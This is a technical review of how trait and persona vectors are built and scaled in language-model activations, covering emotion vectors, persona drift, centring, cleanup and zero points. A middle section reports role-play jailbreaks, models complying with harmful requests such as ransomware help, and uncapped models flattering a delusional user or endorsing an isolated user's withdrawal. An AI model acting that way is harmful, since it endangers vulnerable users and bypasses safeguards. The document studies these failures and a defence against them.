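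In Gemma 2 27B, 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the unpleasant side of the first component. This could be because the model represents emotions as more unpleasant than people do, or because the list contains more unpleasant words than pleasant ones. The replication used independent human ratings of 161 of the emotions to predict where each would fall. It predicted that 101 would fall on the unpleasant side, but only 88 did. Gemma showed no tendency to place emotions further toward the unpleasant end than the ratings implied (p = 0.99), so the paper attributes the imbalance to the word list.

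That seems right for the imbalance, but the test could not have detected a gloominess that affected all emotions equally. Subtracting the grand mean sets the average position to zero, and the intercept in an ordinary regression absorbs any remaining constant shift. With 93 emotions below zero and 78 above it, the pleasant ones must also lie about 1.2 times as far from zero on average as the unpleasant ones, in any model with those counts.

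The vectors can be sorted into ten families. Fear and overwhelm has 29 members and low mood has 32, while compassionate warmth has only 8. Many of the words are near-synonyms (the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.99), but each one counts fully in the grand mean, so fear has almost four times the weight of warmth. Dropping the fear family would shift every vector by about a fifth of the distance between that family's average and the grand mean.

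The calm vector shows some signs of this imbalance. For each of twelve emotion vectors, Hollowell looked up the five words it most strongly promotes in the model's output, and had a Claude model judge whether at least two fitted the emotion. The vectors for happy, proud, desperate and surprised passed in all six Gemma models, but calm passed in only one. Its words were pleasant but not specific to calm, such as "satisfied" and "enjoy" in the 27B base model. The toy example predicts this for calm when most of the emotions on the list are unpleasant, but five words per model are weak evidence, and comparing calm with a more balanced list would be a better test.

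### Default answers and the average role

*The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, uses an average of many categories to study a model's persona, the character it presents in conversation. The model's ordinary answers take the place of a single emotion, and the reference is an average over roles:

**a** = **μ**(default answers) − average of **μ**(role) over all roles

The average excludes the default answers, but including them would change only the length of **a**, as with the emotion vectors. The study covers 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The axis uses only roles that the model played fully, without mentioning that it was an AI.

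The roles' first component supports the idea that resemblance to an assistant is a major way in which personas differ. The researchers computed it without the default answers, and when they placed those answers on it afterwards, the answers fell 3% of the full range from one end. On each of the next nine components, the default answers were at least 27% from either end. But the study's lower bound of 0.71 for the cosine between the axis and the first component at the middle layer corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two aren't interchangeable.

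A tenth of the roles is evidently enough to rebuild the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it in Qwen3-32B from 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 questions. Its cosine with the published axis was 0.964, about the same as between two of their own runs (0.969). But a random sample has roughly the same mix of roles as the full list, so this doesn't show what would happen with a different mix, such as one without ghosts or bards. A more reassuring result is that *The Assistant Axis* repeated its PCA with 240 traits instead of roles, and the first component again seemed to measure resemblance to an assistant, with "conscientious" and "methodical" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

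The researchers then measured how the projection onto the axis changed during conversations. Three other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems as in therapy, and the nature of AI. In coding and writing conversations, the projection stayed in the range typical of default answers. In the therapy and AI conversations, it fell steadily in all three tested models and with all three simulated users. The researchers call this persona drift.

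### A change of persona or a change of topic

The fall in projection could mean that the model was slipping out of its usual character, or that the conversation had turned to subjects and styles that project lower on the axis regardless of who is speaking. The role-play and default answers responded to the same questions, so the questions' topics don't explain the difference between them. But a ghost brings up death and a bard uses verse, so the average role differs from the default in content and style as well as identity.

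Some of the study's results fit the topic explanation. The researchers used a separate model to convert each user message into a vector, then used that vector to predict the projection of the next reply. The latest message alone accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the projection, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the projection changed from the previous reply.

The topic explanation also predicts a low second figure, so that figure alone doesn't show that the model's persona has some momentum. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in the projection, earlier turns have no separate effect, and the contributions of consecutive messages correlate at 0.5, as they might when a conversation stays on one subject. The latest message would then account for only about 12% of the variation in the change. The researchers conclude that the position depends mostly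 on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

Genre may also affect where a reply falls on the axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis "only as a measurement scale", without treating it as the one true direction of the assistant persona. It finds that some features linked to stories push the model along the axis in the same direction as features active in role-play. The paper suggests that a model may distinguish assistant from role partly with the same machinery it uses to distinguish assistant from story. A low projection could therefore come from a model that is still acting as an assistant but writing a literary reply.

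Changing the language alone can lower the projection. Yoo and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B's default answers in 31 languages, with no instruction to play a role. Only the English answers lay above the threshold that *The Assistant Axis* had set from English data, and answers in languages with less text on the web tended to fall further below it. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model is closer to role-playing in those languages, which would fit with reports that harmful answers are easier to get in them. But when asked to play a role, the model did so fully in only 38% of replies in the least-resourced languages, compared with 82% in the best-resourced. This is surprising if the model was already closer to role-playing in the least-resourced languages, although its poorer command of them might explain it.

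The models' behaviour gives the persona explanation more support. In one experiment, *The Assistant Axis* had the models play one of the 275 roles and answer an unrelated question, then asked for help with something harmful, such as a ransomware attack. The lower the projection of the first answer, the more often the model complied with the second request (|r| = 0.39–0.52). The models got the same 440 harmful questions in every role, so differences in topic can't explain the pattern.

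The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the type of role clearly matters. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. A low projection therefore seems to indicate that the model might behave differently, without showing how. The experiment assigned roles through explicit instructions, so it doesn't directly test whether models change character by themselves during a conversation about grief.

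The researchers tested the axis by intervening on it in natural-looking conversations. They set a floor for the projection, close to the average for default answers, and raised any activation whose projection fell below it, a method they call activation capping. They tried it on role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a character. At the best settings in Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to these prompts by nearly 60%, and average performance on four tests of ability barely changed.

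They also replayed troubling conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. In one, a user who believed they were awakening an AI said their family was worried. Uncapped Qwen replied "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged and steered the user toward healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed an isolated user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model identified serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

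The user's messages were the same each time, so topic can't explain the difference between the capped and uncapped replies. The axis clearly affects behaviour in these cases. But capping raises a low projection whatever lowered it, so we can't tell from the replays how much of the original fall came from the topic. We also can't tell from a few striking conversations how often a fall leads to a bad reply.

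*Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on different descriptions of AI users. All four resulting models shifted away from the assistant end of the axis, and the model trained on the antisocial description moved furthest. Capping the shift had no effect on how far the models endorsed the claims they had been trained on, so in this case the fall in projection accompanied the change in behaviour but did not cause it.

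A projection might also stay steady while behaviour changes. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models in long coding sessions and found substantial persona drift in some of them, mainly in their self-descriptions and tone. *The Assistant Axis* had found the projection stable in conversations about coding, among other subjects. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different models and measures and the *ContextEcho* sessions were much longer. Still, stability over 15 turns is weak evidence that a model will keep its character through a day of programming.

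Separating persona from topic would require holding the text fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) did this for a simpler contrast. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generated each reply once, under a neutral prompt, then processed that same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Subtracting one run's activations from the other's cancels the words of the reply exactly and leaves the effect of the speaker description.

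Nadaf also built topic and style contrasts and compared the small sets of directions that each produced across four domains. About 90% of the persona set lay outside the topic set, and 82% lay outside the style set. So persona is largely distinct from topic in the model's activations, at least when the prompt states the persona outright.

A similar design could test persona drift. Researchers could measure the projection of a late reply in a therapy conversation, then remove everything before the user's last message and measure the same reply again. If the projection were equally low both times, the last exchange would be enough to explain it. If it were higher the second time, the earlier turns would account for at least part of the drop.

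## General or neutral text as the reference

A researcher who has only one set of texts, such as 200 fantasy stories, can't compare it with the average of many categories and needs a different reference. Ordinary text is the easiest to find. Some researchers subtract its average activation from the average for the target texts. Others find the main directions in which its activations vary and remove those directions from the trait vector. Texts that suit one method can be a poor choice for the other, because subtraction depends on what the ordinary texts have in common and removal depends on how they differ.

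### Subtracting the average of general text

Jorgensen and colleagues proposed the subtraction in 2023 for behaviours that are easy to illustrate with examples but have no obvious opposite. They model each activation on the target texts as

**x** = α**f** + **b** + noise

Here **f** is the direction for the behaviour, and α is how strongly a text shows it. The offset **b** is the same for all the model's activations, and the noise is whatever is peculiar to one text. Over many texts the noise averages out, which leaves about α**f** + **b**, where α is now an average. If the mean activation on general text is close to **b**, then

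mean of target texts − mean of general text ≈ α**f**

The researchers call this mean-centring. Their general text was 200 short web pages from an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

The result is an ordinary difference in means with web pages as the comparison set, and the model behind it rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the noise differs from text to text, since otherwise averaging doesn't cancel it. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote all the fantasy stories, and the prompt limited each one to ten lines, so the vector also contains features of GPT-3.5's writing and of that length. The second is that the web pages have no distinctive features in common.

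In the story experiment, the researchers used 200 stories in each of three genres and ranked the model's tokens by how strongly each genre's vector promotes them. At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the plain averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports all had the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After the subtraction, fantasy had "enchanted" and "mystical", science fiction had "humankind" and "interstellar", and sports had "victorious" and "cheering".

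The bottom of the ranking shows what the web pages contributed. In layer 1, the centered fantasy vector most strongly suppressed tokens such as "Advertisement", "News" and "Reply", and the science fiction vector suppressed tokens such as "Reuters" and "votes". "Celestial" and "Primordial" were near the top for both genres. The fantasy vector therefore seems to be partly a contrast between fiction and web journalism, so any short story might get a higher "fantasy" score than a news report.

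The researchers also tested whether centering improves steering. They averaged GPT-J's activations over prompts containing worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to the activation for a bare prompt like "England:". At layer 15, subtracting the web-page mean raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English words into French.

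Centering did not help at every layer. The researchers had expected it to help most where anisotropy was strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict the gains. The subtraction may also remove ordinary features of English prose that have little effect on the average cosine. That would help explain why centering the fantasy vector at layer 1 of GPT-2 XL changed its top tokens from "mine", "mad" and "Ard" to "Elven", "warrior" and "jewel", even though activations in the model's first layers have little common offset.

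### Later uses of mean-centring

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tested the idea again in GPT-J with web pages chosen in the same way. They compared adding a vector to the activation with multiplying the activation by a matrix called a conceptor. The conceptor is computed from the spread of a task's activations, and it shrinks an activation most in the directions where that spread is smallest.

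| Task | Adding the plain mean | Adding the centered mean | Conceptor | Centered conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Capitalizing a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |

Centering nearly doubled accuracy on two tasks when the researchers added a vector, but it changed the conceptor results by less than four points. A likely reason is that the plain mean contains **b**, so adding it gives the activation a second copy of an offset it already has. Multiplying by a matrix adds no second copy. (Each figure is the best over all layers and settings, so the table compares the methods at their best.)

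This evidence concerns steering and doesn't show that web text is a good reference for scoring. Many later studies need no reference text because they contrast two sets of texts, which cancels the offset, as Zeng and colleagues point out. Others subtract a different average. Xenos and colleagues subtract the average of their concept means, but this didn't protect their simpler vectors from an unbalanced mix of topics. Their main method, which also uses how the centered activations vary, kept 88% of its steering score on the unbalanced data without any topic labels.

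### Deleting the main directions of neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could still influence the scores from their emotion vectors. They added a cleanup step, which other researchers have since copied:

1. Run the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and record the activations.
2. Use PCA to find the directions in which these activations vary most.
3. Keep the leading directions, **p**₁ to **p**ₖ, that together account for 50% of the variance.
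4. Subtract from each emotion vector its projection onto every direction kept.

In symbols, the last step is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **p**₁)**p**₁ − … − (**v** · **p**ₖ)**p**ₖ

Suppose each activation has two coordinates, register and warmth, and the trait vector is (2, 4) because the warm texts were also more casual. If the neutral texts differ only in register, their main direction is (1, 0). The projection of the trait vector onto this direction is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4), which contains only warmth. The subtraction removes 4 of the vector's squared length of 20, or 20%.

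After cleanup, neutral texts vary less in their scores, but their average score can still be far from zero because PCA centers its data first. Bringing that average to zero also requires subtracting the neutral text's mean.

The 50% rule can also remove very different numbers of directions from different models. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, applied it to two small Qwen2.5 models, and in each, one direction accounted for more than 99% of the variance among neutral texts. Any threshold from 30% to 70% would have removed only that direction. In a model whose variance is spread more evenly across directions, the same rule could remove dozens.

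### What cleanup changed in practice

Researchers have built the neutral set in several ways. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* used the original prompt to generate 500 dialogues between a person and an AI, five on each of the 100 topics used for the emotion stories, and screened them for emotional content. In *Reading Between The Lines*, a study of simulated court witnesses, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 250 neutral stories.

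| Study | Model | Neutral set | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dialogues | Same qualitative findings with and without cleanup |
| *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* | Gemma 2 27B | 500 dialogues | Correlation with human valence ratings: 0.68 before, 0.72 after |
| Khan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 3B | 12,810 short comments | AUROC for emotions: 0.61–0.62 before, 0.88–0.89 after |
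| Vetticaden and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 250 stories | Average rank of the right emotion after cleanup: 3.9 out of 23 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | 40 stories | Highest correlations with valence after cleanup: 0.76 and 0.83 |

Only the first three results compare vectors before and after cleanup. Vetticaden and colleagues compare their result of 3.9 with the 12 expected by chance, which shows that the vectors work but not that cleanup helped.

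In Claude, the main benefit was that scores fluctuated less from token to token. In Gemma, cleanup removed 18% of the variance of the raw emotion vectors. A vector that loses 18% of its squared length turns by about 25 degrees, a substantial change, but the correlation with human valence ratings rose by only 0.04 and the correlation with arousal ratings by 0.05 (from 0.62 to 0.67). These gains are small given that only 45 emotions were rated.

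The 18% is more than one would expect from deleting random directions. If each of the 500 dialogues contributes one averaged activation, at most 250 directions are needed to explain half the variance, and deleting 250 random directions out of 4,608 would remove about 5%. The emotion vectors therefore overlapped with the ways neutral dialogues differ, but one can't tell from the percentage alone whether the overlap was a confound or part of the emotion.

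The effect in Qwen was much larger. Khan and colleagues built vectors for eight emotions from labelled online comments, and before cleanup these were only slightly better than chance at recognizing emotions in new comments. The cleaned vectors also had more effect on the model. The researchers steered the larger model with the difference between the positive and negative emotions and measured the shift in its preference for answering "positive" over "negative" when judging tweets. At the highest strength, the raw direction shifted it by 0.28, the cleaned one by 1.21, and the most effective of 50 random directions by 0.59.

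The single direction that dominated the neutral comments may reflect their length. Khan and colleagues averaged activations over all the ordinary tokens of a comment, including the first, whose activation is often very large. If the first token has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the others have 0, the average is 100 for a 10-token comment and 40 for a 25-token comment. Vectors for emotions that people express in shorter comments would then mostly measure shortness. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this problem by starting the average at the 50th token, which may be one reason their raw vectors needed less correction.

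Khan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a text was positive or negative from all eight emotion scores. Its accuracy was slightly lower with the cleaned vectors in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. This isn't surprising if the same unwanted direction affects all eight raw scores, because a classifier can learn to combine them so that the direction's effect cancels out. This isn't possible with a trait score from a single vector, because there are no other scores to combine it with.

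### What makes a set of texts neutral

A set of texts can be neutral on average even if none of its texts is neutral. It can also be far from neutral on average although its texts hardly differ in the trait. Suppose each text in a set has a known amount of warmth:

| Reference texts | Warmth of four texts | Subtracting their mean | Deleting their main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite assistant dialogues | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Takes 2 units of warmth out of the trait vector | Leaves warmth alone |
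| Two fond letters and two angry complaints | 3, 3, −3, −3 | Takes out no warmth | May delete warmth itself |

Subtracting a mean depends only on the trait's average level in the reference texts, whereas deleting directions depends only on how the trait varies across them. Web pages can therefore be a reasonable choice for Jorgensen and colleagues, who subtract a mean, but they are risky for deletion because the web contains both affection and abuse. Screening the texts for emotion, as the Gemma replication did, makes more sense when the researcher plans to delete directions.

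Whether a text is neutral also depends on the trait. A dialogue about tax forms may be neutral with respect to rage, but it is probably calm. Subtracting the mean activation on such dialogues from the mean activation on calm stories could remove much of the calmness the researcher wanted to measure. Dialogues screened for emotion may still vary in politeness or confidence, which makes them a poor neutral set for vectors that measure those traits.

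The neutral texts should also resemble the texts to be scored in every other way, because cleanup can remove only variation that occurs in the neutral set. Vetticaden and colleagues built both their emotion vectors and their neutral set from short stories, then used the vectors to score testimony from opioid lawsuits. Neutral stories don't contain objections, exhibit numbers or one-word answers, so the cleanup doesn't remove the effects of these features. Emotion scores for one real witness ranged from about 0.05 to 0.30, while scores for the simulated version ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. The researchers attribute the gap to the simulator. They may be right, but some of it could come from the difference between real transcripts and generated text.

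The dialogues in the Gemma replication had a similar gap. When the cleaned vectors scored 47,274 documents, 36 of the 171 had their highest score on a bare numeral, typically the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name in a collection of chats. Generated dialogues would rarely if ever contain such placeholders, so cleanup had no chance to remove their effect. (The model may also gather emotional information at names, in which case the digit is not purely a confound.)

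Cleanup also leaves differences that appear only in emotional material, such as a peculiarity in how a collection depicts disgust, because neutral material doesn't contain them. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the procedure on models that process both text and images, building vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and generated pictures. Even after cleanup, the relations among the emotions depended more on the source of the material than on the model. On a measure where 1 means the same pattern of similarities, the median was 0.95 for different models with the same source, but 0.66 for different sources with the same model. In the vectors from one set of face photographs, for example, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger.

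### Too few neutral texts

A small neutral set may not show which directions vary most. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and one confound varies with 21 times the variance of every other direction. A standard approximation for PCA in many dimensions gives the expected match between the first component and the true confound:

| Neutral texts | Cosine with the true confound | Share of the confound removed |
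|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 250 | 0.73 | 53% |
| 500 | 0.83 | 70% |
| 12,810 | 0.99 | 98% |

With 40 texts, deleting more components would help little, since deleting all 39 would remove only about 17% of the confound. It would also do little damage, because 39 arbitrary directions make up less than 1% of the space. The usual problem with a small neutral set is therefore that most of the confound stays in the vector. Deletion could do more damage if the set contains a few unusual texts. For example, two stories about funerals among 40 supposedly neutral ones could produce a leading component that runs from sad to cheerful.

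The 40 stories that van der Ben and colleagues used may have worked better than the table suggests, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A direction as dominant as the one in Qwen would be easy to find with 40 texts. A simple test is to split the neutral set in half, run the cleanup with each half, and see whether the trait scores agree.

### Deleting part of the trait

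Even a large, well-matched set can remove part of the trait. Suppose the trait vector is perfect at (0, 5), with no register and 5 units of warmth. But casual speakers in the neutral dialogues also tend to be slightly warmer, so the activations are (4, 2), (2, 1), (−2, −1) and (−4, −2). Their main direction is (2, 1), scaled to length 1. The trait vector's projection onto this direction is (2, 1). Cleanup subtracts this projection, which changes the trait vector from (0, 5) to (−2, 4).

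| Reply | Register, warmth | Score before cleanup | Score after cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, very warm | (2, 2) | 10 | 4 |
| Casual, slightly warm | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Formal, neither warm nor cold | (−2, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Formal, slightly cold | (−2, −1) | −5 | 0 |

The scores are dot products with the vector. After cleanup, a formal reply with no warmth gets the same score as a casual reply that is very warm, and a slightly cold reply gets the same score as a slightly warm one. Cleanup removed 5 of the vector's squared length of 25, or 20%, the same share as in the earlier example, where it removed a genuine confound.

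In one result from the Gemma replication, cleanup may have removed part of the trait being measured. The replication repeated the whole procedure on the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Cleanup raised the correlation with human valence ratings from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered the correlation with arousal from 0.28 to 0.18. Neutral dialogues may differ in how lively their vocabulary is, and deleting that variation would also delete some of the arousal. With 45 emotions, the drop could also be chance. At the main layer, cleanup raised both correlations, so whether it removes a confound or part of the trait may depend on the layer as well as the texts.

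## Choosing the zero point and the unit

Even a trait vector free of confounds is only a direction, and a score also needs a zero and a unit. The zero decides what it means to say that a model scores high on warmth:

| Zero point | What a positive warmth score means |
|---|---|
| Origin of activation space | The projection onto the trait vector is positive, perhaps because of something all activations share |
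| Midpoint of a contrastive pair | The activation is closer to the average warm answer than to the average cold one |
| Answers to a neutral prompt | The model is warmer than when a prompt tells it to be neither warm nor cold |
| The model's default answers | The model is warmer than it usually is |
| Start of an episode | The model is warmer than it was at first |

The midpoint depends on how strongly each of the two prompts shifts the answers. In the earlier warmth example, with warm answers at 3 and cold ones at −1, the default answers scored +1 relative to the midpoint. If the cold prompt had asked only for some reserve, and its answers had projected to 1, the same default answers would score 0.

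A neutral prompt is itself an instruction, so a model told to show no particular warmth may become drier than it is with no instruction. Its ordinary answers will then look warm by comparison. Using the model's default answers as the baseline avoids this problem. This baseline suits questions about departures from the model's habits, such as the persona drift in *The Assistant Axis*, but not questions about the habits themselves.

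The start of an episode is a useful baseline for measuring change, but it may consist of a single reply. If that reply projects one unit lower than usual, every later reply scores one unit too high, and a plot of the episode shows a lasting jump after the first turn. Averaging several opening turns makes this less likely.

### Why a neutral value is a mean

The origin is usually a poor choice of zero point, even though a list of zeros appears to contain nothing. Work on concept erasure, which edits activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a concept, shows why. *LEACE* (2023, short for "least-squares concept erasure") proves that an edit achieves this exactly when all the groups, such as warm and cold texts, end up with the same mean activation. No linear classifier can then beat a constant guess by the usual measures of error.

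This condition doesn't determine where the erased component should go. Suppose four activations have components of 8, 9, 11 and 12 along the trait vector. Replacing all four with the same number k removes every difference between them, whether k is 10, 0 or 500. But the size of the edit depends on k:

average of (x − k)² = variance + (mean − k)²

The average squared change is 2.5 when k = 10, the mean, and 102.5 when k = 0. Setting the component to zero removes the trait but also shifts the activations by ten units on average in one direction, perhaps into a region they never normally occupy. If the model's output then changes, the researcher can't tell whether the missing trait or the shift caused it.

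*LEACE* derives the smallest edit for activations with any number of dimensions. For a trait with two groups, its formula reduces to

r(**x**) = **x** − t**v**, where t = (Σ⁻¹**v**) · (**x** − **m**) / (**v** · Σ⁻¹**v**)

Here **v** is the difference between the group means, Σ is the covariance of all the activations, and **m** is their overall mean. The number t measures how far **x** lies from **m** along the corrected difference, Σ⁻¹**v**. The edit moves **x** back along **v** by that amount, so an activation at the mean doesn't move.

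Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, use the same kind of neutral value to measure how much a part of a model matters. They replace the part's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts and record how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls. Replacing the activation with zeros would mix the part's importance with the damage done by an activation the model has never encountered.

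The mean is neutral only relative to the texts used to compute it. If warm texts project to 3 and cold ones to −1, an equal mixture has a mean of 1, but a mixture with nine warm texts for every cold one has a mean of 2.6. Setting every text's component to 2.6 hides which group it came from, but 2.6 is still a fairly warm value. *LEACE* therefore gives a good reason not to use the origin, but it does not identify the point at which a model is neither warm nor cold.

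Scores can also be informative when the group means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank texts usefully after erasure. For example, suppose every cold text scores 1, while three warm texts score 0 and a fourth scores 4. Both groups average 1, but three of the four warm texts score below every cold text. The AUROC is 0.25, and reversing the sign of the score raises it to 0.75.

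### Interpolating between two prompts

Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), which Ma and colleagues published in January 2026, is meant to give trait scores a meaningful zero and unit by tying both to a judge's ratings. The model answers the same questions under a prompt that calls for the trait, one that calls for its absence and one that calls for neither. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100. The score for the neutral answers comes from their position in activation space instead.

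Let **h**₊, **h**₋ and **h**₀ be the mean activations for the positive, negative and neutral prompts, and s₊ and s₋ the average ratings for the first two. The method has three steps:

1. Compute **v** = **h**₊ − **h**₋ and **d** = **h**₀ − **h**₋.
2. Compute the weight w = (**d** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**). If it is below 0, set it to 0, and if it is above 1, set it to 1.
3. Compute the score, s₋ + w(s₊ − s₋).

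The weight is the position of the neutral answers on a scale where the negative prompt is 0 and the positive prompt is 1. The third step converts this position into the judge's units.

Suppose the negative answers project to −1 and the judge rates them 10, while the positive answers project to 3 and the judge rates them 90. If the neutral answers project to 2, they are three quarters of the way from the negative answers to the positive ones, so the weight is 3/4 and the score is 10 + 0.75 × 80 = 70.

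Now suppose the researcher writes a milder negative prompt. Its answers project to 1, and the judge rates them 20. The neutral answers have the same projection as before, but it is now halfway between the two ends, so the score is 20 + 0.5 × 70 = 55. The model's score has dropped 15 points only because the prompt that sets the bottom of the scale changed.

The failed assumption is that the judge's ratings rise in a straight line with position along the vector. A line through the first pair of anchors rises 20 points per unit, so answers at position 1 should have been rated 50. With that rating, the score would again have been 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. Their actual rating was 20, so the ratings follow a curve that is nearly flat between −1 and 1 and steep between 1 and 3.

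Neither 70 nor 55 is necessarily right. If the curve gets steadily steeper, answers at position 2 should be rated between 25, which continues the gentle slope, and 55, which lies on the straight line between the two nearer anchors. In that case, the original score of 70 is impossible. The simplest check is to have the judge rate the neutral answers too.

Real activations also have many dimensions, so the neutral answers may lie far from the line between the two prompts. If the negative answers are at (−1, 0), the positive ones at (3, 0) and the neutral ones at (2, 6), the weight is still 3/4, even though the neutral answers are further from both extremes than the extremes are from each other. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral answers may not lie on the line and offer clipping and averaging over prompt sets as partial protection.

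Clipping prevents absurd scores, but it can hide a problem. In the first version of the example, neutral answers at 4 and at 6 would both score 90. A weight above 1 means the model showed more of the trait without encouragement than with it, at least along this vector. That should make a researcher doubt the prompts or the vector. Clipping can also make scores look more stable. If three sets of prompts give weights of 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15, clipping reduces their standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.02.

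### A stable score can be wrong

Ma and colleagues tested stability with ten sets of prompts. In one version they changed the questions, and in another they reworded the positive and negative instructions. PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for all five personality traits in all three models. For extraversion, the results with different questions or wordings of the questionnaire were:

| Model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judge's ratings of free answers | PVNI |
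|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0 ± 11.2 | 70.8 ± 14.9 | 37.0 ± 24.9 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |

The last two columns come from the same kind of questions and the same judge, yet they rank the models in opposite orders. The judge's average for Mistral is too uncertain to rank it confidently. But Qwen scores about 20 points above Llama on the judge's ratings and 8 points below it on PVNI, and the spread across prompt sets is too small to explain this reversal. Either at least one method misranks Qwen and Llama on extraversion, or the two methods measure different things.

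The advantage in stability also varies by trait. For agreeableness in Qwen, where both methods gave scores of about 93, the standard deviations were 0.68 for PVNI and 0.69 for the judge's ratings. Scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary with either method.

The reworded instructions kept the contrast about equally strong. For extraversion, one pair asked for a "highly outgoing" persona and a "very reserved" one, and another for a sociable character and a withdrawn one. Good agreement among such pairs doesn't show what a milder pair would give. In the worked example, ten rewordings of the strong pair might all score close to 70 and ten rewordings of the mild pair close to 55. Both sets would look extremely stable, and at least one would be wrong. (The gap of 15 points is 18 times the standard deviation that PVNI had for Qwen's neuroticism.)

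Measurements are stable if they agree when repeated, and valid if they measure the intended trait. A method that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly stable but not valid. In their discussion of limitations, Ma and colleagues say their main claim is that scores vary less across prompts, and they don't claim that the absolute values are independent of the judge.

### Four units for the same projection

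Suppose activation A has a length of 100 and activation B has a length of 50. Their projections onto the trait vector, scaled to length 1, are 10 and 8. In a reference set, the projections have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the activations have an average length of 80.

| Unit | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 10 | 8 |
| Cosine with the trait vector | 0.10 | 0.16 |
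| Standard deviations above the reference mean | 3 | 2 |
| Fraction of the typical length | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The cosine reverses the order because it divides each projection by the length of that activation, whereas the other units divide every projection by the same number. Changing from raw projections to cosines can therefore alter rankings and AUROC, which changing to one of the other units would not.

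Raw projections are the simplest choice within one layer of one model. They are hard to compare across layers, because activations generally get longer as each layer adds to the running sum, and even harder to compare across models.

Scherbakov and colleagues use cosines when they look at one concept at a time. Cosines for different concepts can have different averages and spreads, so for comparisons between concepts they subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation:

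z = (cosine − reference mean) / reference standard deviation

Each analysis has its own reference set. A z-score of 2 for fear means that fear was two standard deviations above its mean in that set. If planning also scores 2, it doesn't follow that fear and planning were equally strong in the model, because a concept that hardly varies in the reference texts can get a large z-score from a tiny change.

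The standard deviation also depends on whether each observation is a token or a whole reply. If the tokens of a 200-token reply varied independently, reply averages would have a standard deviation about 14 times smaller than that of single tokens, so a shift of 0.1 token standard deviations would be 1.4 reply standard deviations. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real ratio is smaller, but "one standard deviation" is still ambiguous unless the researcher says whether it refers to tokens or replies.

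Standard deviations are also convenient for interventions. Mohapatra and Bassett define one unit as one standard deviation of the reference activations along a direction. They move one part of a model by two units each way and measure how a later part responds, using the later part's own units. This lets them compare parts whose raw activations have very different sizes.

Scherbakov and colleagues use a different unit for steering, the average length of an activation at that layer, and tried steering vectors 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 times that length. This makes steering strength comparable across models in one sense, but the average length includes the component that all activations share. Suppose two models have activations of length 100, with a shared component of length 95 in one and 50 in the other. The parts that differ between texts, at right angles to the shared component, then have lengths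 of 31 and 87. A steering vector of length 25 is 80% as long as that part in the first model and 29% as long in the second.

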